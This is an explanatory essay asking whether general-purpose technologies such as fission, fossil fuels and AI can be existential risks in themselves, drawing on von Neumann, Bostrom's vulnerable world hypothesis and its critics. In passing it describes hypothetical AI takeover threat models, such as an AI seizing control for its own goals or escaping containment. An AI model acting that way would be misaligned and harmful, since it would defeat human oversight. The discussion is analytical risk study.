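# Can a general-purpose technology itself be an existential risk, apart from specific applications?

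## What it means to call a technology itself an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Lists of such risks usually name events, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Some writers instead name a technology, arguing that a powerful general technology is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. Others reply that only particular uses, designs or institutions are dangerous, so governments can deal with those and keep the rest. If the first group is right, banning the worst uses will not be enough. Writers have had this argument about nuclear fission, fossil fuels, nanotechnology, mirror life (organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones) and artificial intelligence.

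### Von Neumann's claim

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped develop nuclear weapons and then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early statement of the first view in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He argued that the world had entered a crisis caused by geography and politics rather than by accidents or human errors. For two centuries, industrial societies had absorbed the tensions of technical change by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. By the 1950s they were running out of room. Weapons and communications could affect the whole planet, while states had stayed roughly the same size.

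Von Neumann thought nobody could separate the useful parts of a technology from the harmful ones. Nuclear weapons belong to the same family as useful ways of releasing energy, and a scheme to improve the climate would rest on the same knowledge as a scheme to wreck an enemy's harvests. He thought that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise. He wrote of technological power in general that "its danger is intrinsic", yet the same essay describes technology as neutral and indifferent to the purposes people use it for. The two remarks are compatible because the danger he had in mind comes from the size of the effects compared with the size of the Earth and its states, and can arise without malice in the inventor or a flaw in the device.

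He gave three reasons why banning a particularly nasty technology would not work. First, the sciences are so intertwined that in the long run a ban would succeed only by ending all technical progress. Second, a ban rewards whoever breaks it, so it needs worldwide enforcement. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. Third, and most important in his view, prohibition ran against the whole ethos of the industrial age. He would have preferred to abolish war but doubted that practical arguments against war would hold, so he settled for a long series of small, correct decisions.

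His record as a forecaster is mixed. He expected deliberate intervention in the climate within a few decades and thought energy might become as free as air, but neither happened. His passing remark that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit has held up better. His main evidence for inseparability was the experience of people who tried to keep military science apart from open science and succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. That evidence concerns secrecy, and it bears less on techniques that need rare materials or large plants, which inspectors can find and count even when the physics is widely known.

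### The terms of the question

Von Neumann wrote about technology at large, but the kind that matters most here is what economists call a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define it as one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among the historical examples. AI is a more recent candidate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat it as a general-purpose technology in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) and cite a comparison with electricity and the combustion engine.

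Some technologies in this debate do not meet all three criteria. Fission has led to power stations and bombs but has not spread through most industries, and mirror life would be a single branch of synthetic biology. They are useful for comparison because their dangers are easier to pinpoint. The last criterion causes the most trouble for risk assessors. If a technology makes further inventions possible, its dangers include those of things nobody has invented yet, so no list of its applications is ever complete.

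The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), who sorts risks by scope and severity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Scope ranges from one person to nearly all future generations, and severity from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk is at the far end of both scales. Most catastrophes are not, and even the world wars and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term with no single crisp definition, according to the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, and only some global catastrophes would end in extinction.

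Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from his fellow philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the distinction matters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the war that kills everyone ends a human history that might otherwise continue for a billion years.

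Extinction is only one of the four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's definition. In the others, humanity never reaches mature technology, reaches it in an irreparably dismal form, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technical change could therefore also count as an existential catastrophe, which is a problem for proposals to give up technology entirely. Bostrom also defines "risk" by what a reasonable observer should believe on present evidence. In his example, a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion is unsafe to enter as long as you cannot tell. A technology can be an existential risk in this sense even if it turns out to have been harmless.

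Calling something a risk factor is a weaker claim than calling it an existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take the term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves humanity less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the war might push states to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

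### Misuse, accident and structure

Many discussions of AI attribute harm to either misuse or accidents. Misuse is deliberate, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election or fits a drone with a bomb and target recognition. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes, and they added a third, structure. A technology can change the situation people are in, and so push careful and well-meaning people towards dangerous choices.

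One historical example is the railway before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables meant that a European state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows that a technology could help cause a war without misuse or malfunction, but does not prove that this happened in 1914.

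The AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Better data collection and analysis might let one state track another's submarines and missiles well enough to destroy them first. A state that feared this would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. AI would have raised the chance of the resulting war even if the war itself involved no AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered the scenario's plausibility an open question.

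"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" distinguishes structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. Removing an attacker's motive or access would remove much of the danger of misuse, and a more careful engineer would remove much of the danger of accidents. A structural risk would stay about the same. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

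The categories overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors at a time when the company's new chief executive was thinking of closing the unit, so commercial pressure contributed to the accident. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter put it between accident and misuse, since nobody intends the harm. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed in the same thread that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that no specific person or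 organisation was in the wrong. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries.

Von Neumann's claim is structural. Of the three categories, only structure allows a technology to be dangerous when nobody abuses it and nothing goes wrong with it. But a structural danger depends on both the technology and the world around it, which makes the claim harder to decide than it looks. Two people can agree on the facts about 1914 and still disagree about whether to blame the railways or the alliances and war plans. Their disagreement is usually about which could more easily have been different.

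### Three meanings of the claim

People who say that a technology is an existential risk may mean quite different things by it.

In the most literal sense, a technology is itself an existential risk if its operation could cause an existential catastrophe without an attacker or further invention. Fossil fuels are the obvious candidate, since burning them releases carbon dioxide whatever the user intends. An AI system that took control from humans in pursuit of its own goals would be another.

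A technology is dangerous by default if, given the world's present policing, rivalries between states and mix of human motives, its many possible uses together make catastrophe likely, even if no single use is likely to cause one. The vulnerable world hypothesis extends this idea to technological development as a whole. The word "default" matters because the same technology might be fairly safe under other conditions. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that has immunity, and that it matters whether a missile shield arrives before or after the missiles.

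The weakest meaning is that the technology is a risk factor. Hardly anyone disputes this about AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace ways in which systems already in use in 2022 could raise existential risk from other sources, for instance by feeding an arms race between states that then cut corners on safety and stop cooperating on other dangers. These effects don't require AI with human-level general intelligence. But the claim is too easy to satisfy, because almost any invention that changes how states fight or how people communicate will make some catastrophe more likely. It may also make others less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that AI could help greatly in dealing with existential risks, and they do not try to work out the net effect.

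The controversy is over danger by operation and danger by default, especially for AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the extinction risk as mostly stated in vague and a priori terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how current systems could lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers a precise probability. It is weaker against danger by default, because nobody can describe in advance the worst uses of a technology that makes further inventions possible. But anyone who defends the claim on those grounds has to explain what evidence could count against it.

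### Blocking the worst application

The claim that a technology is dangerous by default can at least be tested by asking how much of the risk would remain if a ban or a technical fix completely blocked its most dangerous application. If most of the risk would remain, it makes sense to attribute it to the technology rather than to that application, which would be the problem if most of the risk disappeared.

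The test depends on how the possible disasters combine. Critics of AI risk often say that the feared scenario requires a chain of events, in which a system escapes its containment, becomes powerful enough to take over the world, and does so before anyone notices. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls this a conjunctive model. All the conditions must hold, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If five independent steps each have an even chance, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. In a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied to the critics that AI risk is disjunctive, because there are several chains, each sufficient by itself, and a defender has to deal with all of them.

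A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology opens twenty independent routes to catastrophe over some period, each with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 81.8 per cent, so the total risk is 18.2 per cent. Closing one route completely would lower the total to 17.4 per cent, and governments would have to close eleven to halve it. Now suppose another technology has a single route with a probability of 18 per cent. The total risk is almost the same, but one successful ban would remove all of it.

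| Illustrative technology | Total risk | After closing the largest route |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty routes of 1 per cent each | 18.2 per cent | 17.4 per cent |
| One route of 10 per cent and nine of 1 per cent | 17.8 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| One route of 18 per cent | 18 per cent | 0 |

The middle row shows that the test's answer is a matter of degree, and it also depends on how one counts applications. "Biological weapons" could be one application or fifty, so a person who wants a particular answer can get it by lumping or splitting. It is more sensible to count everything that a single measure could block as one route. For example, if one set of controls on DNA synthesis would stop fifty kinds of attack, those fifty count as one route.

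This calculation assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that one disaster happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. Real routes are seldom independent. The total would be only 1 per cent if all twenty disasters always happened together, and 20 per cent if no two could happen in the same period. In both cases, and in any between them, closing one route reduces the total by at most one percentage point, as long as the other routes stay the same.

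Banning one application may change the risks from the others. A group bent on mass killing that loses access to one weapon may turn to another, so the ban would reduce risk less than the table suggests. It could also reduce risk more, if the inspectors who enforce it learn to spot other dangers. If the routes have a common cause, the best measure may not target any application. For example, if a war between great powers would make all twenty routes more likely, preventing the war could do more good than closing several of them.

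## Easy nuclear weapons and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Governments can keep a weapon out of most people's hands if making it requires something scarce. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if this obstacle had not existed. He used the answer to suggest that continued invention might eventually make catastrophe very likely under present political conditions, whatever the inventors intended.

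### Glass, metal and a battery

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed by the remark, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. In the thought experiment, the fictional Szilard also realises that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

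He would want to keep this secret, but his colleagues would see little reason to stop publishing unless he explained the danger, and every explanation would spread the idea further. Other physicists would discover it anyway as the science advanced, and before long any inventive student could work it out.

Suppose Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics in the US outside a few secure laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs wonder what the government is afraid of. Some of them work it out and tell a friend to show that they know. Someone who objects to the ban publishes the secret on principle. Even if everyone who knows the secret is very discreet, a leak is almost certain when enough people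 know it. If 300 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will is about 95 per cent. An American ban would also not stop scientists in other countries.

The remaining option is to control the ingredients. Governments could not eliminate metal, but they could ban glass-making and seize windows, batteries and magnets. People would hide some of these, and broken glass would remain in the countryside for years. The public would probably accept such measures only after nuclear explosions had destroyed several cities. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, while police raid homes and execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb any more. Even then, the survivors would remember how to make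 one, and could do so again once someone relearned how to make sheet glass and generate an electric current.

Real history turned out better, even though nobody kept the secret. The United States responded to Szilard and Einstein's warning by building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and without its spies, it would have taken only a year or two longer. The two superpowers' arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Yet by 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group had ever had any.

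*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives figures that show how much of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon was due to the material. The energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, while the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that a person who already had plutonium would need alarmingly little else to make a crude bomb. The knowledge spread, as von Neumann would have expected, but inspectors could still look for reactors and enrichment plants, whereas they would have had nothing comparable to look for if the ingredients had been glass and batteries.

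### The claim and its threshold

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. In Bostrom's view, fission was a grey ball, and humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

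The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is the claim that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, which is why murders happen even in well-run countries. Second, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when they think their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many mostly want money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they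 suffered greatly for it.

The hypothesis allows for civilization to survive. A period of vulnerability could end if someone invented a good enough defence, or if policing and international cooperation became much stronger. But "sufficiently" and "extremely likely" are loose terms. If the world survived a dangerous technology, a defender of the hypothesis could always reply that it must have moved far enough from the default condition. The claim would be testable, even in principle, only if the defender specified beforehand how much policing and cooperation is enough.

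The threshold for devastation is more precise. At least 15 per cent of the world's people must die, or world GDP must fall by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Estimates put the drop in world output during the Great Depression at no more than 15 per cent, and the economy regained most of that loss in a few years.

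Such an event would leave up to 6.8 billion survivors, who might rebuild, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines a separate existential version of the hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe is the default outcome. An argument for the ordinary version does not establish this stronger claim. He set the bar lower for the ordinary version because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic political measures, and people might reasonably accept those to avoid something well short of extinction. Easy nuclear weapons are close to the border between the two versions. Destroying hundreds of cities would not end human history, but the loss could be permanent if every recovery ended the same way once people had glass and electricity again.

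Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not try to prove either version. He does think the evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

The easy bomb is the model for Type 1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single attack does, the less easy it has to be for the technology to qualify as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make only one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably escape, and the technology might not qualify. If they could instead make a pathogen able to kill billions after a single release, it would qualify, because only one group has to succeed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and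 biological weapons, so the threat is not purely theoretical.

In Type 2a, destruction may remain difficult, but a few powerful actors can cause it and have strong incentives to do so. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each be fairly confident of being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and many strategists think this made the Cold War more stable. If submarines had been easy to track, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI scenario, missile launches had been hard to detect, and one explosion had destroyed other missiles over a much wider area, whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and escaped fairly lightly. Each government would have known that the other was making the same calculation. Bostrom calls this "safe first strike". Unlike in the easy bomb scenario, the destruction might be caused by normal leaders with normal motives.

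In a Type 2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm devastates civilization even if no single actor could. The example is a world where the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so emissions that would have warmed the planet by 3°C warm it by 15°C or 20°C instead.

Type 0 covers accidental catastrophes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954, however, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute to the reaction. They expected a yield of about 6 megatonnes and got 15. A similar mistake in 1945 would have ended life on Earth if the atmosphere had been flammable.

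Bostrom nevertheless hesitates to count this as a clear case of Type 0. If the scientists had known of a 1 per cent chance of igniting the air, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and the cause would then have been rivalry, as in Type 2a. For Type 0, he requires that people would have used the technology even if they could have coordinated, because they expected the benefits to outweigh the harms, and that this expectation was disastrously wrong. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into an exotic form of matter, which physicists consider extremely unlikely.

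Type 1 meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, which was whether the danger would remain if one person or organisation behaved differently, even though it looks like ordinary misuse because every attack is deliberate. In the easy-bomb world, stopping one bomber would save a city but barely reduce the general danger. The same technology would be much less dangerous if only a handful of people could use it.

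### How many attackers it takes

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. The figure is a guess, but the argument can hold even if the guess is far off, because with a sufficiently powerful technology, very few attackers would be enough.

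He suggests that if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the toll per attacker may be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Dividing the number of deaths at the 15 per cent threshold by the toll per attacker gives the number of attackers needed to reach it, if every attack succeeds and no two attacks hit the same people.

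| Deaths per attacker | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion people | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 67 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 670 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

A residual of 8,000 people is more than enough to cause devastation in all five cases in the table. So is a residual of 4,000, so a programme that talked half of these people out of attacking would not prevent devastation in any of them. Halving the residual helps only if the number of attackers needed lies between the old size and the new one.

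This also explains Bostrom's estimate that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take, and the number is equally likely to be in each order of magnitude (1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000). Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.30 of an order, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30. If the possible numbers are spread evenly over *n* orders of magnitude, and the residual stays within that range, the probability of devastation falls by about 0.30 divided by *n*, which is 10 percentage points for three orders and 5 for six.

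For example, suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation lies between 1 and 10,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. With 8,000 willing attackers, the probability of devastation is about 98 per cent. Halving their number to 4,000 lowers it only to 90 per cent. Cutting their number by 99 per cent, to 80, lowers it to about 48 per cent.

The even spread over orders of magnitude reflects ignorance, and someone who knew more about a particular technology should use a different one. The calculation also assumes that everyone in the residual can get and use the weapon. At first, perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use a new technology, and screening them could reduce the danger considerably for a few years.

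In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the residual is not a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian rule creates many of its members and worries that surveillance meant to stop them could produce more. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The mechanism is believable, but a novel cannot show how common it is. The logarithms also limit the objection, because doubling the residual raises the risk by at most the amount that halving it would lower it. A policy that created some new fanatics could therefore still be worthwhile if it stopped most attacks. A stronger reason to reduce the residual is that this might delay a catastrophe and leave time to build defences.

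### A ball with strings attached

The easy bomb is a single device with one use, so it is a poor model of a general-purpose technology such as electricity. But the hypothesis refers to a set of capabilities. The formal definitions of Types 2a and 2b are broader still, referring only to "some level of technology", so a whole industrial economy could be vulnerable without any one invention being the cause. Bostrom also uses "technology" to include scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies.

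He admits that the plain urn is unrealistic and suggests several changes. The balls could have textures that give a clue to their colour. The urn should be long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. A crowd of prospectors should be grabbing at the balls all at once, instead of one careful hand. Strings or elastic bands should join some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along.

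The strings are the most important amendment here. A general-purpose technology makes further inventions possible, so it would be a ball with many strings. It could be white and still pull a black ball out of the urn. DNA synthesis machines are a smaller example. They have many good uses, but Bostrom advises thinking twice before speeding up their development, because they could directly help someone make a biological weapon.

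The test of blocking the worst application also applies to the strings. If screening customers would cut the only string that leads to a black ball, the danger comes from that application. If many strings lead to dark balls, or nobody can tell where they lead, the general technology is dangerous by default. The hypothesis allows for this possibility but does not show that it is true of any particular technology.

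It is easy to take this reasoning too far, because nearly every discovery eventually contributes to something terrible. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, points out that if nuclear war or artificial general intelligence killed billions of people, quantum mechanics or the standard design of computers would have been a black ball, although nobody would have predicted it at the time. By the same logic, metalworking would be a black ball in the easy-bomb world. A claim about the risk of a general technology is therefore informative only if it specifies how much more likely the technology makes a catastrophe, and how soon, compared with a world without it.

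Artificial intelligence could fit the hypothesis by helping people make other dangerous inventions, as a ball with strings would, or by being dangerous itself. The second danger could arise in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task, which Bostrom treats as a possible real case of Type 2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

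### The Friendly World hypothesis

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World hypothesis. He defines it roughly as the claim that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He thinks many people in science and technology take this for granted and have never had to argue for it, and he says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. The hypothesis suits a policy of pursuing basic science as fast as possible and banning only obviously harmful products, such as leaded petrol and asbestos.

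Nielsen deliberately did not define the friendly world hypothesis as the denial of the vulnerable world hypothesis. Both could be false, for instance if there were an even chance that a black ball would turn up. Both could also be true, because Nielsen's definition concerns the end of civilization, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of people. A technology that reliably killed two billion people and then became impossible to use would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's definition but still friendly by Nielsen's. People who argue about the two hypotheses therefore need to agree first on which disaster they mean.

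One argument for a friendly world is that somebody would have stumbled on a simple recipe for disaster by now if one existed. Nielsen accepts that this has some force for disasters that could happen by chance. But matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of accidents have produced only a tiny fraction of them. A scientist who understands the underlying physics might go straight to the dangerous arrangement instead of searching at random.

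Expert intuition is not a reliable guide either. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". He had taught physics and chemistry. Without the new nuclear physics, his view was sensible, because nothing in ordinary experience suggests that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city. The example shows that a black ball could surprise well-informed people, but it does not make one likely, since experts have also been right to dismiss many alarming ideas.

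Nielsen used to think that whether such recipes exist depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history and environment. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can fight it. He also imagines a civilization that unknowingly lives in a vulnerable world. Its planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and burn with the oxygen. A chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry works, the inhabitants would be protected mainly by not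 knowing about it.

How dangerous a technology is also depends on what people have already built. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building rules, so Nielsen would assess whole combinations of technologies and institutions rather than single inventions. This approach fits poorly with the urn metaphor, in which each ball has a fixed colour. It is less of a problem for the formal hypothesis, which refers to a set of capabilities and to political conditions. It also weakens von Neumann's remark that the danger of technological power is intrinsic, since the danger would depend partly on the setting.

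Neither hypothesis can be tested with a normal experiment. If someone invented a cheap device and destroyed the world with it, that would refute the Friendly World hypothesis, but it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypotheses are from what they know about nature. He regards fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons as a reason for caution, since people probably did not anticipate any of them.

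### Whether invention is a lottery

Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look like a matter of luck. Engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, and he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, like the tree of inventions that players can unlock in a strategy game. Even a rough map can help, just as a good mechanic can tell which of a car's thousands of parts has failed by knowing roughly how they work together. With a good enough map of technology, governments could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He also points out that all three features of the semi-anarchic condition concern what people do with inventions, not how societies choose what to invent.

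He offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and he concedes that Bostrom makes the urn a little less random by giving the balls textures. The disagreement is about how much anyone can foresee. A mechanic has repaired many similar cars, but nobody has watched another civilization go through its inventions. The map would probably be accurate close to existing technology and inaccurate further away, where surprises like the chain reaction come from. Publishing a map of the most dangerous inventions would also raise Szilard's problem again, because attackers could use it to decide where to look. Nielsen thinks something like this has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several ambitious people to start what are now the leading companies.

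*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disputes a different assumption, that drawing one ball leaves the others unchanged. Vaccines and protective equipment make a new pathogen less dangerous, so one invention can lighten the colour of another. The essay calls such inventions antidotes and argues that if every black ball has one, drawing several balls at once is safer, because the antidote could then arrive before the black ball or with it.

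The logic is correct, but the benefit may be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls in random order, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes before the black ball half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both come out in the same handful, and the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the black ball rises from 50 per cent to about 54.5 per cent. To gain much more, people would have to draw a large share of the balls at once.

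Even this assumes that discovering the antidote makes people safe. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter objected that a defence may have to reach everyone and keep working, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. The essay's author replied that an antidote could be defined as a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if both appear together. This definition answers the objection but doesn't show that such antidotes exist. The commenter also thought that some technologies might have no antidote except preventing their use, which the author considered unlikely but could not rule out.

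Several people have tried to use the urn model to quantify the catastrophic risk from invention, including Engler and Fischer (2024) in *Drawing blanks and winning*. *A toy model for technological existential risk* concludes that the absence of a black ball so far gives little reason to expect that none will come. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that at the outset every proportion of black balls, from none to all, is equally likely. After *n* harmless draws, the chance that the next *n* will also be harmless is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which falls towards one half as *n* grows.

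This starting assumption is very gloomy, since it gives even odds that the first invention in history would have been fatal. Someone who starts out believing that black balls are very rare or absent will reach a much more comforting conclusion from the same record. Thousands of years of harmless draws therefore do little to settle whether the world is vulnerable or friendly. *A toy model* also warns that its use of the urn may be naive.

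## Fossil fuels and harm from ordinary use

People have already changed the global climate with a general-purpose technology. Steam engines, and later combustion engines, spread through mining, factories, farming and transport, kept improving, and made railways, cars and aircraft possible. They ran mostly on coal, oil and gas, which release carbon dioxide when they burn. The damage comes from ordinary uses such as heating homes, moving goods and growing food, and it would happen even if nobody misused an engine and no engine broke down.

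Most of the useful work that engines do, however, does not require a fuel that emits carbon dioxide. A steam turbine in a nuclear power station does the same work as one in a coal plant, and an electric motor can replace the engine in a car. Except in harder cases such as aircraft and steelworks, engineers can now separate the benefit from the harm, which von Neumann thought impossible. But the steam engine had been in use for more than two centuries before the replacements became cheap, and by then burning fossil fuels had already warmed the planet.

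### A small gain for each user

A person who burns fuel gets all the benefit but shares the harm with everyone else. According to *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of emissions at the current level add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. That is about five tonnes a year for each of eight billion people. Someone who emitted this much for 80 years would warm the planet by about 0.2 billionths of a degree, which is too little for anyone to notice. Eight billion people doing the same would add 1.6°C.

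Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, spread evenly over eight billion people. The person who emits it bears one forty-millionth of a dollar of that damage. Someone who considers only their own costs will therefore emit the tonne to save one cent, even though emitting it makes people as a whole worse off if it saves less than $200.

This is the incentive behind Bostrom's Type 2b vulnerability, in which many people each do a little harm. Bostrom imagines an action that is open to almost everyone and saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income. If half the world's people take it, civilization is devastated. Few people would take it if X were zero, but more would as X grew. He thinks the value that would tempt half the world is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent, which is less than $120 for someone who earns $12,000 a year.

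Moral persuasion would help only a little. Suppose people became altruistic enough that the value of X needed to tempt them doubled from 1 to 2 per cent of income. This would prevent disaster only if the private gain lay between those two figures. If the gain is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude between 0.1 and 100 per cent of income, the chance of that is about 10 per cent.

The figure of 1 per cent is a guess. Bostrom bases it on how little most people give to global charities, and he admits that people might sacrifice much more to avoid causing a disaster than to prevent one. The example also leaves out governments, which could tax the action until it was no longer profitable. But governments face a similar temptation, because a country with 2 per cent of the world's emissions pays the full cost of its own cuts while most of the benefit goes to other countries. Even a state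 that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly would need enough other states to adopt it. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

Cheaper clean energy reduces the incentive to burn fossil fuels. Once solar power costs less than coal, a person who chooses coal loses money, so X is negative for that choice. UNEP found that solar and wind power have grown faster since the 2015 Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. This change has not yet been large enough to reduce emissions from burning fossil fuels, which rose again in 2025.

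### What a worse climate would have required

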